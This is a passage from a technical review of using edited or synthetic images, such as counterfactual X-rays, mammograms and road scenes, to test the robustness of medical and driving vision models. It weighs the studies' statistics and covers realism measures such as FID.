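The best simple change varied from row to row, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which one to use. Even so, the mammography results are mixed. The counterfactual images were much better for the Clearview, but worse than all five simple changes for the Lorad. For the 2000D, the simple changes predicted almost no loss of performance, and the counterfactual prediction was only slightly closer to the truth, so it must have missed most of the real loss.

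### Why the correlations look so high

The scanner experiment on X-rays combines two opposite changes. Classifiers trained on IDC images did worse on Philips images, while classifiers trained on Philips images did better on IDC images. The results therefore form two clusters, and two distant clusters produce a high correlation even if there is no relationship within either. Suppose the average change is +d in one cluster and −d in the other. Suppose also that individual classifiers vary around these averages with a standard deviation of s, independently in the synthetic and real tests. The correlation is then

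r = d² / (d² + s²)

If d is three times s, r is 0.9, although the synthetic test is useless for comparing classifiers within a cluster.

Kendall's τ can help check whether the counterfactual test predicted more than the direction of each classifier's change. It is the number of pairs of classifiers that the two tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Eighteen classifiers make 153 pairs, 81 of which contain one classifier from each training group. If all nine classifiers in one group improved and all nine in the other got worse, a test that predicted only the direction would order those 81 pairs correctly. With a random order inside each group, the other 72 pairs would cancel out on average, and τ would be 81/153, or 0.53. The reported value was 0.49, so the scanner experiment provides no evidence that counterfactual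 images can rank classifiers trained on the same manufacturer's images, which is what a hospital would need when choosing a classifier for a new machine.

The same calculation gives better results for the other X-ray experiments. For recorded sex, a τ of 0.70 means about 107 more pairs in the same order than in opposite orders. Pairs from different groups can contribute at most 81 of these, so τ within the groups must average at least 0.36. For scanner and sex together, it must average at least about 0.26. These tests therefore gave some information about which classifiers were more robust. But many of the classifiers share a design and all those in a group share test images, so the results are not independent, and the researchers report no significance tests.

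Performance rose when the generator made Philips images look like IDC images, as it did on real IDC images. This also supports the method. The comparison has no control images to show whether the generator changed the scores simply by degrading the images, but degradation would probably have lowered performance in both directions.

However, the simple changes were a weak comparison. The researchers applied each at one fixed strength for every target scanner, so none could imitate a particular machine. A stronger comparison would match each image's brightness values to the target scanner's typical distribution, which also requires no diagnoses. Stammel and colleagues say they chose the simple changes to represent common robustness tests, not every way of predicting performance.

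### What the generator had already seen

The generator was trained on images from every group in the experiments, including the target scanners and both recorded sexes. The results therefore support using synthetic images to test changes that already appear in the available data, but not a change to a scanner that nobody has collected images from.

Stammel and colleagues reply that the generator needed no diagnoses from the target groups, only images and records of the scanner and sex, and that it was not trained on any of the patients used for testing. A hospital may have thousands of scans from a new machine but very few confirmed cases of a particular disease among them. The generator could learn from all the scans how the new machine's images look, then apply that look to confirmed cases from the old machine. This would reduce the need for confirmed cases from the new machine, but it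 works only if the disease looks much the same on both machines apart from the differences the generator has learned.

The edits to recorded sex are harder to interpret. The researchers say these edits may include differences in anatomy, in how staff took the images, and in other cues that happen to accompany sex in the data. Such edits can help predict a drop in performance without identifying its cause.

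Killeen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling*, compared synthetic and real results. They generated full-body CT scans of imaginary patients with a given sex, age, height and weight, rather than editing scans. The models estimated body fat and muscle as percentages of body mass. The researchers deliberately trained them on groups in which body volume predicted these percentages well, then tested them on people for whom it did not.

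The average error for body fat was 1.20 percentage points on 75 real patients like those in training and 3.66 on 75 real patients from the other group. For muscle, the error rose from 1.43 to 5.54. Tests on synthetic patients correctly put the errors below 2 points for the familiar group and above 3 for the other. A conventional method, which gives more weight to familiar patients who resemble the new group, predicted errors for the new group of 1.31 for fat and 1.65 for muscle.

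The full range of errors did not match at first, because people of the same age, sex, height and weight can have different amounts of fat and muscle. After Killeen and colleagues discarded synthetic patients outside the limits that defined each real group, the errors matched closely. A hospital would rarely know these limits. The remaining differences between synthetic and real errors were not statistically significant, but with 75 real patients per group, the tests could miss a moderate difference. As in the study by Stammel and colleagues, the generator had to learn from people similar to those in the target group.

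### RadEdit and its two masks

Changing the scanner affects the whole image, but removing a disease while leaving a medical device in place requires more precise control. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) uses a diffusion model with two masks. The edit mask marks where to apply the text instruction, and the keep mask marks what must stay the same. The rest of the image may change slightly to blend with the edit.

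As in LANCE, the model estimates the noise at each step both with guidance from the text (ε_guided) and without any text (ε_plain). RadEdit uses the guided estimate only inside the edit mask:

ε = m_edit · ε_guided + (1 − m_edit) · ε_plain

The model uses ε to produce a slightly cleaner image x. The method then restores the protected region from x̂, a version of the original image with the same amount of noise:

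x_new = m_keep · x̂ + (1 − m_keep) · x

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to simulate three kinds of shift. An acquisition shift is a change in how or where staff took the images. In a manifestation shift, the disease appears together with different visual features. A population shift is a change in the patients' characteristics, including their anatomy and the devices in their bodies.

For the acquisition shift, the researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive cases from one dataset and negative cases from another. The classifier could succeed by recognising which dataset an image came from, for example from the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. The researchers then removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 positive images and left the other features unchanged.

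The manifestation shift concerned pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain instead. Only 1% of the images in the dataset showed a drain without a pneumothorax, including 16 in the test set. The researchers made 628 more by removing the pneumothorax from images that showed both.

For the population shift, they added fluid (oedema), pacemakers or consolidation (dense patches of lung) to mostly healthy X-rays. The models had to outline the lungs. The table gives accuracy for the two classification tasks and the Dice score for the outlines. The Dice score measures overlap and reaches 100 for a perfect match.

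| Test | Model trained on narrow data: real → edited | More robust model: real → edited |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 removed | 99.1 → 5.5 | 74.4 → 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | 93.3 → 17.9 | 93.7 → 81.7 |
| Lung outline, oedema added | 97.4 → 93.8 | 95.5 → 93.9 |
| Lung outline, pacemaker added | 97.4 → 85.0 | 95.5 → 87.3 |
| Lung outline, consolidation added | 97.4 → 85.9 | 95.5 → 88.1 |

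Pérez-García and colleagues use the more robust models to argue that artefacts don't explain the large drops. The argument is convincing for the two classification tasks, where the robust models did far better on the same edited images. But the 74.4% and 76.0% for COVID-19 measure different things, because the real test set contains both positive and negative cases, while the edited set contains only negatives. A model that always answered "negative" would score 100% on the edited set. For pacemakers and consolidation, even the robust model lost more than 7 points, and the comparison can't show whether the cause was a real weakness or a poor edit.

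Real images support the chest-drain result. An earlier study by Rueckel and colleagues found that pneumothorax classifiers did much worse on real X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax. The 16 real cases in the test set are too few to measure accuracy precisely, but they could also provide a useful check, because a classifier with 93% accuracy should get about 15 of them right and one with 18% accuracy only about three.

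These edits are especially useful when the test set has the same bias as the training data. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut then, because the shortcut still gives the right answer. Changing the suspect feature can reveal the shortcut without an unbiased set of real images.

### What the masks prevent

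The generator has learned the same correlations as the classifiers. When Pérez-García and colleagues used LANCE, which has no masks, to remove a pneumothorax, it also removed the chest drain, so the edited image could not be used to test whether the classifier relied on the drain. LANCE also moved the edges of the lungs when it added oedema, so the original outlines no longer matched the image. The robust model's Dice score was 78.9 on these images and 93.9 on RadEdit's, and a tester might have mistaken the editing error for a weakness in the model. Part of RadEdit's advantage came from a better method of recovering the original image's noise. With LANCE's older method, RadEdit scored 86.2.

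DiffEdit, another editing method, uses the text to predict which region to change, but its masks for pneumothorax were not accurate enough. They had a Dice score of only 18.4 against expert outlines and often included the drain. Even with an accurate mask, DiffEdit could leave visible seams at the edge. Without reliable automatic masks, RadEdit depends on someone outlining the disease and any device that must stay. It also cannot test how well a model outlines the lungs after the heart is enlarged, because the correct outline would change.

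In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) later ran RadEdit on 240 requests to add or remove a finding. Two readers, who did not know which method had made each image, judged 82.1% of the results valid. The requested change was missing in 7.9%, and 7.1% had an unintended change. Afaq and Raza's own editor did better, with 93.3% valid and 1.7% with unintended changes.

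Failed edits at this rate cannot explain a fall from 93.3% to 17.9%, but they could explain much of the robust pneumothorax classifier's 12-point loss. If 8% of the edited images still showed a pneumothorax, a classifier that correctly detected the pneumothorax in those images would lose about 8 points. The original study filtered its images with an automatic score, which may have removed some of the failed edits.

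### What radiologists noticed

In *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed half of a set of 800 edited chest X-rays. They judged 93% realistic, and six of the eight requested findings appeared in at least 89% of the images meant to show them. But the image editor, which doesn't use masks, often enlarged the heart as well. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of images with added oedema, which is medically reasonable, but also in 35% to 50% of images for each of the other findings.

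These extra changes complicate the study's main conclusion. Cooke and colleagues added one finding at a time, and four chest X-ray models also raised their scores for other findings, which the researchers interpret as evidence of shortcuts. But if the editor also enlarged the heart, a model that reports an enlarged heart is correct. The editor also often added oedema by accident, and two of the models tended to report oedema whatever the researchers had added. The evidence for shortcuts is stronger for findings that the editor rarely added by accident, such as hernia. Adding oedema changed the models' scores for hernia too.

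The readers in that study saw no real images, which the researchers say may have made the realism ratings too favourable. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. The real images, like the edited ones, often received only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism.

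Radiologists may also fail to recognise synthetic X-rays from general-purpose image generators. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image to add a disease to a normal X-ray. Four radiologists identified 34.0% of these edited images as synthetic, compared with 56.1% of images made from text alone. They also called 7.6% of real X-rays synthetic. The researchers told the radiologists which finding each image was meant to show, so the study didn't measure how often they would have recognised the disease without being told.

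An image can look plausible and still lack the feature it should show. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Google's Nano Banana to generate ultrasound images of neck arteries for people with higher or lower body mass index. An expert rated the images' plausibility 4 out of 5 on average. But when the expert tried to identify the image with the higher index in each of 50 pairs, they were right in 18, wrong in 16, and could not tell in the other 16.

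Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration warn in *Beyond Fidelity* that an image can get a good automatic similarity score even if it contains impossible anatomy. Their toolkit therefore also reports the share of images that break at least one anatomical rule, such as a limit on the shape of a cell.

### Tests of uncommon findings

Peng and colleagues also used Nano Banana to test existing models. They added a small calcified granuloma, usually a harmless scar from an old infection, to 100 normal chest X-rays and left 100 pneumonia images unchanged. The model's average probability that the normal images were normal fell from 0.754 to 0.721, and its AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.957. These drops are small, and traces of the editing may have caused them instead of the granuloma, because only the normal images were edited.

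In another test, the researchers removed letters and other markers from both groups of images, and the AUC hardly changed. But AUC depends only on how the images rank, so this test can't rule out that editing raised every image's pneumonia score by the same amount. Passing the normal images through the editor without adding a granuloma would be a better control.

Peng and colleagues found a larger effect when they edited retinal photographs to add a tessellated pattern, in which the blood vessels beneath the retina are more visible. For central serous chorioretinopathy, a build-up of fluid under the retina, a moderate pattern reduced the model's average probability for the correct diagnosis from 0.996 to 0.822. A mild pattern had little effect on most diseases. The pattern edits averaged 4.56 out of 5 for plausibility, but testing whether the probability falls as much in practice would require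 real photographs with and without the pattern.

Surgical objects left inside a patient are a more dangerous rare case. *SurgRFO* (2026) describes a generator that adds such objects to synthetic X-rays like those surgeons take during an operation. Radiologists rated the synthetic images about as high in quality as real ones and were only moderately good at telling them apart. Training on the images improved several types of detector, including on images from another institution. The synthetic objects therefore resemble real ones closely enough to be useful for training, but a tester would need to know whether a detector misses the same share of synthetic and real objects, which these results don't show.

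## Driving studies that alter road scenes

Adding an object to a road scene often changes the correct answer, unlike changing the X-ray scanner, so a driving test needs new answers as well as new images. Some researchers have people write the answers, while others rely on a general rule, most often that the car should drive as it did before the edit. Labelling by hand is slow and tends to cover few scenes. A rule can cover thousands of images but is sometimes wrong.

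### Fifty objects in 29 scenes

CoLT-Drive, which Tang and colleagues built at NVIDIA, has hand-labelled answers. All of its 3,536 images come from 29 real road scenes. The researchers chose scenes with a clear view of the lane and free space 15 to 35 metres ahead. They excluded scenes with bad weather, or with a traffic light or queue that would already determine what the car should do. The inserted object is therefore the main reason for the car to do anything unusual.

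The 50 types of object form five groups of ten, based on what they require of a driver rather than how they look:

- living things, such as a dog or a cyclist
- solid objects, such as a ladder or a shopping cart
- road hazards, such as a pothole or an oil spill
- full blockages, such as a fallen tree or a mudslide
- harmless things, such as a plastic bag or a shadow

An image editor may interpret "the left of the lane" differently in each picture, so annotators marked the left, centre and right positions in every scene. Gemini 3 Pro Image then inserted the object at the marked coordinates. When an edit failed, the researchers restarted from the original photograph so that errors would not build up. Some objects appear in all three positions, which can change the correct response. For example, the car should move right if a dog is on the left of the lane, and left if it is on the right.

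Each image has two versions, one with the surrounding traffic and one with the other vehicles edited out. If a model slows down only when the other vehicles are present, it may be reacting to them rather than to the object.

### A pothole and a dark stain

The model under test receives the image, the car's recent motion and a navigation instruction. It chooses one of five speed actions (keep speed, slow down, yield, creep or stop) and one of five steering actions (keep lane, nudge left or right, or change lane left or right). The label for image x is a set P(x) of acceptable pairs, since several responses may be safe. Accuracy is the share of images for which the model's pair â belongs to the set:

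Acc = (1/N) · Σ 1[â_i ∈ P(x_i)]

One comparison in CoLT-Drive adds either a pothole or a dark stain to the same stretch of road. Both look like dark patches, but the car should slow down and move slightly to one side for the pothole, and keep its speed and lane for the stain. A model that either avoids or ignores every dark patch will get one of the two wrong. CoLT-Drive has six contrasts of this kind, including one between an upright cardboard box and a piece of cardboard lying flat.

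Three people independently labelled the 1,768 images with traffic. They chose exactly the same set of actions for 78.5% of the images and settled the rest by discussion. They disagreed most often about road hazards, at 35.6%, because slowing down in lane, steering around the hazard and stopping can all seem reasonable.

The labels for the images without traffic include every action accepted for the versions with traffic, plus any that became safe once the vehicles were gone. A model that gives the same answers to both versions therefore can't score lower on the images without traffic. GPT-5.5 scored 1.6 points higher on them, which the extra acceptable answers alone could explain.

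### Better at ordinary driving, worse at rare objects

The table shows accuracy (%) for some of the models. Qwen3-VL-2B is a small general-purpose model, and Alpamayo-1.5-10B was developed for driving. The last five columns cover only the images with traffic.

| Model | Ordinary driving | CoLT-Drive | Living | Solid | Hazard | Blockage | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 83.0 | 91.7 | 64.8 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 91.5 |
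| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 32.1 | 59.3 | 99.7 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12.4 | 50.3 | 36.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 | 38.3 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 58.3 | 32.4 | 29.3 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 16.9 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, KPA | 52.8 | 60.8 | 82.5 | 22.2 | 37.9 | 69.7 | 83.7 |

Fine-tuning the small model on about 200,000 samples of ordinary driving raised its accuracy on ordinary driving from 12.4% to 58.3%, but lowered its accuracy on CoLT-Drive from 50.3% to 32.4%. Part of the gain may come from learning which of several reasonable answers is marked correct, because the ordinary test accepts only one answer per image. The drop on CoLT-Drive is easier to interpret, because the model was tested on the same images before and after fine-tuning, and any acceptable answer counted as correct.

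The fine-tuned model still did well on harmless objects, where the car can usually drive on, but lost most of its accuracy where the car had to react. It also did worse when the other vehicles were removed, falling from 34.6% to 30.2%. The more generous labels cannot explain this drop, so the model probably relied partly on the surrounding traffic.

Tang and colleagues argue that such failures are not merely failures to recognise objects. They attribute 900 of the 1,156 failures to recognition, which seems to suggest otherwise for this model. However, they counted these failures by searching the model's responses for keywords, and the model may have recognised objects without mentioning them, since fine-tuning rewarded only the final action.

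Their remedy, KPA, moves the original model's weights slightly towards those of the fine-tuned model and then trains small add-on modules. It scored 60.8% on CoLT-Drive and kept most of the gain on ordinary driving. But it answered "slow down" for 84.7% of the CoLT-Drive images. The researchers calculate that always answering "slow down, keep lane" would score only 24.7% on ordinary driving, but they don't give the equivalent score for CoLT-Drive, where caution is right much more often. Without that score, it is hard to tell how much of KPA's improvement comes from understanding the objects rather than from being more cautious.

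### The check on 75 real photographs

Five people rated 250 of the edited images and 75 real photographs of unusual road situations without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the edited images averaged 4.31 for realism and 4.47 for plausibility, while the real photographs averaged 4.58 and 4.63.

The researchers also tested their models on the real photographs, 15 for each group of objects, and on 75 edited images chosen to match. The photographs had no compatible motion data, so the models received only the image in both tests. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.93, and 70 of the 78 pairs of models ranked in the same order on both sets.

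The main finding also held on the real photographs. The original small model got 37 of the 75 right, and the fine-tuned version got 23. This gap is more than twice its standard error if we treat the two results as independent. KPA got 46 right, nine more than the original model, but that gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The researchers call KPA's lead over the other versions of the small model their robust conclusion, which seems too strong for 75 photographs. Comparing the models image by image might give a clearer answer.

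A high rank correlation is also easier to get when the models' scores differ widely, and on CoLT-Drive they ranged from 1.9% to 83.0%. The check therefore supports using the edited images to separate good models from bad ones, but it is weaker evidence that the images can rank models with similar scores. Nobody outside the company can repeat the check because the real photographs are private.

The number of scenes is another limitation. Each one supplies about 122 images that share a road, a camera and the same light, so the results are not independent. If N images come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

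N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. With a correlation of just 0.05, the 3,536 images would be worth about 500. The choice of scenes clearly matters for some models. The fine-tuned model scored 38.6% on images from nine of the scenes and 29.6% on those from the other 20, which came from a different dataset. More objects in the same 29 scenes would not show how the models behave on other roads or in bad weather.

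Finally, CoLT-Drive tests only one decision at one moment. "Slow down" can be correct for a fallen tree even if the car must eventually stop, because a real car would decide again as it got closer, but CoLT-Drive doesn't test that later decision. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car would reach an object 15 metres away in about a second. Whether slowing down is enough depends on how hard the car brakes, which the answer doesn't specify. Tang and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a measure of driving safety.

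### Scoring a planned path

Many driving models produce a path, not a choice from a list. When a tester adds a hazard, the path that the human driver originally took may run straight through it, so it can no longer serve as the correct answer. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, instead mark a region H that the car should not enter. They compute the area that the car would sweep along its planned path and count the plan as unsafe if this area overlaps H. A second score also rewards keeping a distance:

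HCC = average of (1 − u) · min(d / d_safe, 1)

Here u is 1 for an unsafe plan and 0 otherwise, d is the smallest distance between the car and the hazard, and d_safe is the required distance. A car that passes one metre from a hazard scores 0.5 if the required distance is two metres.

The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes, and the edits cover several camera views at once. The seven planning models entered the forbidden region in 78% to 92% of cases. Bad edits are unlikely to explain this, since 163 of 168 randomly chosen edits passed a manual check. But these rates would be easier to interpret alongside the share of original plans that cross the same region. If that share were 95%, for example, a planner that entered the region in 78% of cases would have reacted to some of the hazards. The planned paths shifted by an average of 1.25 to 2.20 metres after the edits, mostly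 along the direction of travel, although some of this may be a reaction to the editing itself.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object given in a model's explanation of its action. Explanations of the same scene may differ between models, so each model has its own set of edited images. This suits testing whether a model's explanations are true, but makes it harder to compare scores between models.

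### A rule in place of a label

Software testers have long had to check programs without knowing the correct output. You may not know the sine of 1.7, for example, but you know that sin(−1.7) must equal −sin(1.7). A program that breaks this rule has a bug. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation, and its general form is

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))

where p is the correct program, i is any input, f_I is a change to the input and f_O is the change that should follow in the output. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, and *DeepRoad* (2018) brought the idea to driving models, with weather effects from Photoshop and from a GAN respectively. Their rule was that a harmless change to the image should leave the steering angle as it was, so f_O does nothing.

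Requiring exactly the same angle would be too strict, since a car can safely steer a little differently. Tian and colleagues therefore accept an angle θ_t on the edited image if

(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ̂ is the human driver's angle and MSE is the model's average squared error on the original images. They report an MSE of 0.06 for one model, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. With λ = 1, the test tolerates an error of about 6 degrees, and with λ = 4 about 12. A low λ raises false alarms and a high one misses real mistakes. The rule also gives less accurate models more room for error, because the model's own average error sets the limit.

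### Redrawing the whole scene

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to pictures that a diffusion model has completely redrawn. As in LANCE, a captioning model describes the image and a language model rewrites the caption, changing details such as the weather or the colour of a car. The diffusion model then draws a new picture from the new caption, guided by the outlines in the original image, whereas LANCE recovers the noise behind the original.

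The driving images came from SHIFT, itself a synthetic dataset. The model under test had to label every pixel. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 90% on roads, from 97% to 87% on vehicles, from 97% to 38% on pavements, and by 34 percentage points on pedestrians.

The largest drops may partly reflect wrong labels. Among the images human checkers could agree on, they found that the road was preserved in 98.9%, vehicles in 100%, and pedestrians in only 84.6% (11 of 13). The checkers were not asked about pavements, and a generator that receives only outlines could easily turn a pavement into a grass verge. Redrawing the images from their original captions would also have shown how much accuracy the model loses just because the images no longer look like SHIFT.

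The study's checks on ImageNet photographs are hard to reconcile. People found that 299 of 300 redrawn images still showed the right object, but they judged only 82.7% valid among images that a ResNet-18 had misclassified. The ResNet-18 misclassified 53.3% of all the redrawn images, so if 17.3% of the misclassified images were invalid, at least 9% of the full set must be invalid. A sample of 300 would then contain about 28 invalid images, but the first check found only one. People may have been asked different questions in the two checks, but the estimate from the misclassified images is safer for judging the failures.

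### Driving through a repainted simulator

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) alter the camera images while a car drives through a simulator. The driving model receives images of a forest or a dust storm, while the simulator still computes how the car moves on the original road. This lets them test for lasting mistakes, since a car that steers slightly wrong in one image may correct itself in the next.

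The study compared three ways of repainting road scenes. Instruction editing sends the whole image to an editor with a request such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement then lightly redraws the whole image so that the parts fit together. A separate network outlines the road before and after editing, and the program rejects the image if the similarity score between the two outlines is below 0.9.

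| Method | Images that passed the road check | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 52% | 411 |
| Inpainting | over 99% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | about 88% | 92 |

The check is strict. Human judges found that 16 of the 36 images it had rejected were valid, while three of the 51 it had passed showed a different road, so the true share of valid images from instruction editing may be nearer 70%. The 99% for inpainting is little evidence of picture quality, because the method never alters the road.

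In 108 simulations, a failure meant that one of four lane-keeping models left its lane or hit something. Instruction editing found more than two-thirds of the failures, but people also rated its images the least realistic. The researchers suggest that the unrealistic images may have misled the driving models. But inpainting may also be too easy a test. If the road in a night scene still looks as it did in daylight, a model that relies mainly on the road is unlikely to fail. Real roads look different at night, so neither method's failure count shows how the models would perform in real night driving.

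To run the simulations at a reasonable speed, the researchers trained a small network to imitate each type of repainting, which cut the time per image from about a second or more to 12 milliseconds. They also tried the method on a more capable driving system in city traffic. The system ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with repainted images, but did neither with the simulator's own images.

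### Surroundings that hide a car

Zarei and colleagues also keep one part of the picture and repaint the rest, but they search for surroundings that make an object detector fail. They guide the generator with the detector's gradient, much as other searches use a classifier's. Even with this guidance, the detector missed the vehicle, mistook it for something else or reported an object that wasn't there in only 6.58% of the images. As with other searches, this figure is not a failure rate for real roads.

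The detector tended to miss cars in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain, and did better in high-contrast scenes with bright green leaves. This weakness is plausible, but the images imitate fog poorly. Real fog between the camera and the car makes the car fainter. Here the car keeps its original pixels, so it stays sharp while the road around it fades. Testing the detector on a few real photographs of cars in fog would help to show whether it has the same problem there.

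The researchers also turned some of the failed images into short videos and found that the failures persisted, which they take as a sign that the failures would last over time. But the video generator uses the failed image as its first frame and is designed to keep later frames consistent with it, so some persistence is expected.

### When fog should slow the car

The rule that the output should stay the same does not apply when the edit gives the car a reason to drive differently. Fog does not change the shape of a bend, so the steering angle should stay about the same, but the car should slow down. A test that requires the same speed would pass a model that ignores the fog and fail one that brakes for it. The vision-language models that kept their clear-road decisions in fog, rain and snow would have scored well on such a test.

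Changing the weather or time of day in a road scene can change how a car should drive, and researchers have handled this in different ways. Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because a slippery road may require different steering. They kept dust storms and night, when a careful driver would also slow down, but this matters less in their test because leaving the lane is a mistake in any of these conditions. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses a separate rule for each output. For instance, the car's speed should fall when day turns to night or sun to rain.

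*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to derive test rules from the traffic laws of Germany and California. Each rule names a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected response. For example, if the car is approaching an intersection and the editor adds a red light, the car should slow down. The program looks for a recording that fits the rule, edits it and checks the response. Fewer than half of the edited scenes passed the automatic validity checks, mainly because the requested change did not show up properly in the image.

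Fifteen licensed drivers then judged the driving models' responses in 118 valid cases. The rules' verdicts matched the drivers' 66.2% of the time, not much better than the roughly 50% expected by chance given how often each flagged mistakes. The drivers accepted about a third of the responses that the rules flagged as mistakes, and the rules missed about 39% of the mistakes that the drivers saw. The drivers also often disagreed with one another, so their verdicts are not a firm standard.

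In one disputed case, the editor added snow and the driving model kept its speed. This was a mistake under the rule, but the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough. In another, the editor added a red light and the car slowed down without stopping. The drivers called that a mistake, but it passed the rule, which only required the car to slow down.

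## How realism is measured

An edited image can look convincing and still be useless as a test. It has to meet at least five requirements, and an image can meet four of them and fail the fifth:

- The tester knows the correct answer. Suppose an editor is asked for a tree across the lane but draws a believable tree lying on the verge. The tester expects the car to slow down, but the car is right to drive on.
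- The rest of the scene is unchanged. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, give an example of a street scene with convincing fog that thickens with distance. But a black car and a white van from the original photograph have disappeared, and a model may respond to their absence instead of the fog.
- Geometry and light are consistent. In another of their examples, a simple image-processing program spread fog evenly over the whole picture, so the nearest objects were as faded as the distant buildings.
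- The camera noise is right. Night photographs are usually grainy because the camera amplifies a weak signal. An edited night scene may have every lamp and shadow in the right place but be as smooth as a daytime photograph.
- The situation could occur. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, used photorealistic images of things like a giraffe with five heads. These suited their purpose, which was to find out whether models count what they see, but no camera will ever record one.

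Camera noise is hard to reproduce with any method. In *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026) point out that rendered scenes only approximate the texture, contrast and noise of a particular camera, because a renderer reproduces only what somebody has modelled. A generative model can learn these properties from a small set of real images, but it may also invent details, and the tester no longer knows exactly which pixels belong to the added object.

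### Ratings by people

In many studies, including LANCE and CoLT-Drive, people rate images for realism. People can check most of the five requirements, but they notice different things from the models under test. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that networks trained to recognise objects learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people readily see. A flaw that bothers people may therefore not affect a classifier. Adversarial examples show that classifiers can also be misled by changes that people don't notice.

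Automatic scores take less work, but some of them measure how good a picture looks rather than how realistic it is. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three standard measures of picture quality on KITTI, a set of real road photographs, and on Virtual KITTI 2, a copy of the same scenes made with a game engine. The game-engine images scored higher on all three, because a clean rendering can look better than a photograph.

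Yao and colleagues' own measure compares style instead of content. It takes the responses F_i and F_j of two filters in an early layer of a network, multiplies them at each position p and adds up the results:

G_ij = Σ F_i(p) · F_j(p)

The sum discards the positions of things in the picture and keeps information about texture and colour. The researchers then trained a network on these sums to separate real from synthetic datasets. On this measure, a real dataset not used in training was 0.143 from the real average, compared with about 0.3 for the two game-engine datasets. The measure is useful for checking camera noise and rendering style, but not for checking whether an edit changed the right object.

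### Fréchet inception distance

The most widely used automatic measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network called Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. FID treats each set of numbers as a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures the distance between the two curves:

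FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real and g for generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

FID scores a whole set of images, so it doesn't identify the faulty ones. Suppose 2% of a set's images are wrong by three standard deviations on one feature and the rest are perfect. The FID for that feature is about 0.011, which is about the same as if every image were off by a tenth of a standard deviation. Someone testing a rare case would much prefer the set with the small error in every image. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that a single number can hide obvious visual differences between generators.

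FID also needs far more than 2,048 images to estimate the covariance reliably, and tens of thousands are typically used, according to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026). That many photographs aren't available for a rare case such as fallen trees. FID's assumption that image features follow a bell curve is also doubtful. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that standard datasets fail tests of this assumption. It also cites evidence that resizing the same images with different software can shift FID by several points.

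A shift of several FID points is large by current standards. Yang and colleagues trained generators directly to reduce FID and related distances, and one reached an FID of 0.77 against ImageNet's training photographs, compared with 1.68 for ImageNet's validation photographs. By this measure the generated images were more realistic than real ones, but people still preferred the real photographs. When the researchers averaged the distances from six networks, the same generator's images were 1.89 times as far from the training photographs as the validation photographs were.

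The choice of network matters even more for images unlike those in ImageNet. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes earlier findings that FID underrates faces made by diffusion models, compared with human judgement. Similar problems could affect X-rays or road scenes.

### Distance from real images of the same condition

The Mahalanobis distance can judge one image at a time. A tester collects real images of a condition k, such as fog, and uses a network like CLIP to turn each into a vector. If the vectors have mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, the distance of a new image with vector x is

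d_k(x) = √((x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k))

For a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Ruck and colleagues subtract a second distance, d_0(x), measured from the average of all their bad-weather images. The subtraction is meant to cancel out what road scenes have in common and leave what is specific to fog.

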